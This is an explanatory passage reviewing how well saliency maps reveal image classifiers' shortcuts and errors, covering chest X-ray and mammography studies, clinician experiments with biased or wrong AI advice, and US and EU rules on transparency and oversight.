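These results are compatible with the discovery of the horse tag. The tag was small and visible, and it was present in the pictures the researchers examined. The researchers were experts who could compare the maps with those of a second classifier, and they confirmed their suspicion by editing pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues agree that a map can help confirm a visible shortcut if the developer examines a picture that contains it and makes the map for the label the shortcut predicts. A developer who looks only at horses without tags may see nothing wrong.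 A blurred background is even harder to detect, because the highlights would fall on an ordinary-looking part of the picture. Experts had the same difficulty in the study often cited for the success of saliency maps, where they missed the aeroplane padding until software grouped the maps.

The two studies also measure different things. A successful discovery shows that maps can reveal a shortcut, but not how many other shortcuts they missed. To estimate that, researchers have to plant shortcuts and count how often people find them.

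Software may be able to detect signs of a shortcut that people overlook. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained a program to predict from a single heat map whether a classifier relied on a shortcut. They used pictures of simple shapes and tested the program on classifiers that weren't used in its training. It was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on some pictures that didn't contain the shortcut.

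However, the program had learned from 70 classifiers with the same shortcut and 70 without it. A developer who could supply such examples would already know roughly what to look for. Grouping similar maps doesn't require examples, but someone still has to look at each group, recognize that a blue border has nothing to do with aeroplanes, and change the border to see whether the label changes.

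## Saliency maps in medical imaging

Medicine is a hard practical test for saliency maps. The user is an expert who can read the image without help, so the map has to add to that expertise. The finding may also be tiny, as in the mammograms discussed below, where the median cancer covered 1.3% of the breast. But radiologists can outline the diseased area without seeing the map, which gives researchers an independent standard to compare it with.

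### Maps and radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven saliency methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding. To show how closely experts agree, a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each.

The first measure was overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 50 pixels have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. The second was the hit rate, the fraction of maps whose brightest point falls inside the outline drawn by the first radiologists. One map of fluid around a lung had an overlap of only 0.078 but counted as a hit.

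Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but in the preprint its average overlap was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. In the version published in 2022, its average overlap was 24.0% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'.

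Grad-CAM did outperform the radiologists on two findings. Its overlap for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, was 56.1% higher than theirs. The radiologists' agreement is therefore not a performance ceiling, at least for overlap, although *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which used the same outlines to test language models that read images, treats it as one.

These scores cover only X-rays in which the classifier had correctly detected the finding, so missed diagnoses don't explain them. The classifier detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, but the brightest point of its saliency map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether the errors come from the classifier or the saliency method.

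When saliency maps are scored by whether they highlight the disease, a low score can come from either the classifier or the saliency method. A classifier may detect collapsed lungs by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map would then highlight the tube and score poorly, even though it gives a useful warning. Another classifier may use the collapsed lung itself, but a poor saliency method could score just as badly by wrongly spreading the highlights over half the chest. A good score is ambiguous too, because a map can highlight the disease while the classifier relies on something else.

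### Cancers in dense breasts

Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts*, used several controls to separate these explanations. Dense breast tissue can hide cancers on a mammogram because it looks white, as many cancers do. Jaheen tested whether saliency maps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts, using 1,345 mammograms with outlined cancers, 632 of them from dense breasts. The study applied Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion to each of three kinds of network trained to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones.

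One score was a hit rate that allowed the brightest point to lie up to 5 mm outside the lesion. The other compared how strongly the map highlighted the lesion and the rest of the breast:

lift = log₂ [ (E / lesion area) / ((1 − E) / remaining breast area) ]

E is the share of the highlighting that falls on the lesion. The lift score compares E with the share of the breast that the lesion covers. A uniform map scores 0 whatever the lesion's size, and each extra bit doubles the ratio of E to the lesion's share of the breast. If a lesion covers 1% of the breast and gets 2% of the highlighting, the lift is about 1 bit. Jaheen also mixed in a little uniform highlighting to keep the score finite for maps that missed the lesion completely.

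The table shows the score for dense breasts minus the score for other breasts. The adjusted columns compare cases that are similar in factors such as lesion type, lesion size and breast size.

| Method | Lift, unadjusted (bits) | Lift, adjusted (bits) | Hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −10.4 | −3.7 |
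| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −12.7 | −6.8 |

Before adjustment, every method did worse in dense breasts. The brightest point on Grad-CAM's maps fell on 44% of the cancers in dense breasts, compared with 58% in other breasts. Lesion type explained much of the difference. Clusters of tiny calcium specks made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in other breasts, and maps scored 1.81 bits lower on these clusters than on solid lumps.

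After adjustment, only occlusion had a statistically significant gap in lift, and most of that gap came from one of the three networks. Jaheen also fitted a model that let the effects of lesion type and the other factors differ between saliency methods. This model fitted the data better and gave adjusted gaps of −0.17 bits for Grad-CAM, −0.19 for integrated gradients and −0.24 for occlusion, none of which was significant.

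To test the effect of the image itself, Jaheen made a map without a classifier by marking small spots that stand out from their surroundings. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, about half of Grad-CAM's unadjusted gap, so lesions there are less conspicuous to begin with.

Two other controls tested the classifiers. When random weights replaced the learned ones, the difference between dense and other breasts disappeared, so it depended on what the networks had learned. Jaheen also filled in each lesion with the surrounding tissue and compared the drop in malignancy score with the drop from filling in other parts of the breast. The drop was smaller in dense breasts, which means the classifiers relied less on the cancer there. A map that misses the cancer in a dense breast may therefore accurately show what the classifier used.

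Jaheen tested the saliency methods with ROAD, a deletion test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. In 94% to 99% of the mammograms, removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the model's score more than removing the least highlighted ones. After adjustment, the methods were not significantly less faithful in dense breasts, but the study could have missed a small difference.

The adjusted figures may understate the effect of density. If dense tissue hides solid lumps, calcium specks will make up a larger share of the lesions radiologists find, and adjusting for lesion type will remove part of density's effect. With adjustment only for breast size, the view and a marker of the scanner or site, Grad-CAM's gap was −0.51 bits. The unadjusted figures matter most for a patient with dense breasts, because her doctor sees the worse map whatever the cause. The images were digitized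 films, each containing a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the audit did not cover cancers that dense tissue hid completely.

### Whether a map can flag a wrong diagnosis

A hospital would like a warning when a particular diagnosis is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers reported were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

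For each reported finding, they calculated the share of the map's highlighting that fell on the chest and divided it by the share of the picture that the chest occupied. If 90% of the highlighting falls on a chest that fills 60% of the picture, the result is 1.5. They then asked how often a correct finding scores higher than a false alarm, where 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results for the convolutional network with Grad-CAM:

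| Test site | Highlighting on the chest | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, where it was trained | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence here means how far the output was above the threshold for reporting a finding. It was a modest guide to which findings were false alarms, but better than the saliency map at every site. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the findings cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most highlighting on the chest cut it to 50.3%.

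Adding the map to an error detector based on confidence didn't help. The detector learned at the NIH that a concentrated map was a slight sign of error once confidence was taken into account, but in Hanoi a concentrated map was a sign that the finding was correct, so the detector got worse. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from the different mix of findings at each site.

A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its saliency map looks as sensible as the map for a correct detection. In this network, the Grad-CAM values, before the negative ones are removed, add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map shows where in the image the evidence for the score is, but doesn't provide independent evidence that the score is right.

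The study had no human readers, and its measure, the share of highlighting that falls on the chest, is cruder than a radiologist's judgment. A radiologist can look at the bright spot and see whether there is a nodule under it.

In an experiment on breast cancer decisions with 28 health professionals, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) found that high AI confidence scores raised trust but also led to overreliance and less accurate diagnoses. It may therefore be safer for software to use these scores to select cases for review than to display them beside a diagnosis.

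### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether saliency maps protect clinicians from a model with an obvious fault. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

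Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one, and about half of the participants saw saliency maps with the models' predictions. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

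| What clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with maps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with maps | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the saliency maps recovered only 2.3 of them. That improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), so a moderate benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

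Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen explanations it considered obviously faulty and had expected clinicians to notice. The clinicians may have missed the fault partly because they weren't looking for one. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. A clinician who has never heard of shortcuts has little reason to treat a highlighted collarbone as a warning. The participants also weren't radiologists, who might have found the highlight stranger.

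### Marking a region or showing a similar case

In a 2022 randomized experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice and explanations from a simulated AI. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. Half of the explanations were boxes around the important area, and half were comparisons with a typical X-ray of the suggested disease.

When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical cases. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical cases, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also accepted or rejected the advice faster with boxes, and they were quicker to agree with it whether or not it was correct. Some of the benefit of boxes may therefore come from physicians trusting the AI without checking.

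On everyday photographs, the nearest training examples had helped lay people more than saliency maps did. But physicians already know what a typical pneumonia looks like, so another picture of one may tell them less than a box that directs them to a faint shadow. Radiologists drew these boxes by hand, which made the boxes tidier than real saliency maps. The study also had no group that received advice without explanations, so it is unclear whether either kind of explanation was better than the advice alone.

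### When maps helped radiologists

Saliency maps helped radiologists who were looking for lung lesions. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024), one group of radiologists inspected 50 chest X-rays with AI advice alone, and another group also saw maps. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on diseased and healthy cases, was 79.1% with advice alone and 83.8% with maps. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from healthy X-rays, where accuracy was about 68% without maps and 77% with them.

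*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) uses this result to argue that maps can help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones even if they can't reliably reveal shortcuts. That is a fair reading of Senoner's experiment and fits the difference between the two tasks. A radiologist looking for a lesion can check whether the highlighted spot contains one. Jabbour's participants had to decide which disease explained a patient's breathing trouble, and a highlighted area of the lung often isn't enough to tell them.

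Other experiments found smaller benefits. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

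A 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan showed the largest recent benefit from saliency maps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms first alone, then with AI, and then with AI and Grad-CAM maps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's risk categories by one step. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without maps and 17.8% with them.

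Some of that improvement may have causes other than the maps. Every radiologist used the maps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice could have helped even with a month between sessions. The researchers also altered the AI's recommendations, and if they didn't alter the maps too, a map could contradict the false advice beside it. When a classifier makes a real mistake, its map matches the mistake. The study had only six readers, but its result is a good reason to run a larger trial that varies the order of the sessions.

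### Experts also follow wrong advice

Expertise only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

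An AI that overlooks a cancer can lead readers to miss it too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed them. Readers also spent less time looking at these mammograms. A display that highlights suspicious areas offers little help in these cases, because it may not highlight the cancer.

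Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* and found that 88% considered it important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the kinds of explanation tested. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said a heat map boosts confidence "because I can see what it saw". A heat map justifies that confidence only if it accurately shows which parts of the image the AI relied on.

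### Finding a classifier's reliance on hospital marks

Saliency maps have worked better for researchers looking for faults. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained on chest X-rays from several US hospital systems. One network identified the hospital system an X-ray came from, and its heat maps highlighted the image corners, where technicians place metal markers to show left and right. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A classifier trained on both could therefore predict pneumonia quite well by recognizing the hospital, but this shortcut wouldn't help with X-rays from anywhere else.

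Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found a similar problem in 2021 in classifiers that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Their saliency maps highlighted text markers and image edges as well as the lungs. They also edited images to see whether the suspected features affected the output, and tested the classifiers on X-rays from other hospitals, where accuracy fell sharply.

The researchers could examine maps from many images and run further tests, as with the tag on the horse pictures, but a doctor reading one patient's X-ray can't do that.

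### What US and EU rules require

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. A company therefore can't avoid regulation by adding a heat map to an X-ray classifier, however clear the map is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the law itself excludes image analysis.

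According to the University of Michigan, the FDA's guidance is that developers should make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review its reasoning. Jabbour's experiment directly challenges that approach, since maps that highlighted the wrong part of the X-ray did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model.

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. Many diagnostic classifiers qualify. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must also describe the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of the tendency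 to over-rely on it, and override it.

Neither article requires a saliency map. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A manufacturer that offers heat maps as its means of oversight would have a stronger case if it had tested them with clinicians on the classifier's real mistakes, including the diseases it missed.
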